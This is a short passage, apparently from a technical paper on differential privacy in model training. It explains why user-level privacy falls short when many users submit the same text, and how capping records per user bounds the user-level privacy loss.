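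Even user-level privacy doesn't fully protect a text that many people submit. If 30 employees paste the same confidential memo, it appears in 30 users' data. Deduplication before training would reduce that number, but the formal guarantee would then have to cover deduplication too, because one record can determine whether the program deletes others (Section 5). A simpler option is to cap the number of records per user and choose each user's records without reference to anyone else's data. With a cap of five and a record-level ε of 0.2, the user-level ε is at most 1, however similar the five records are.
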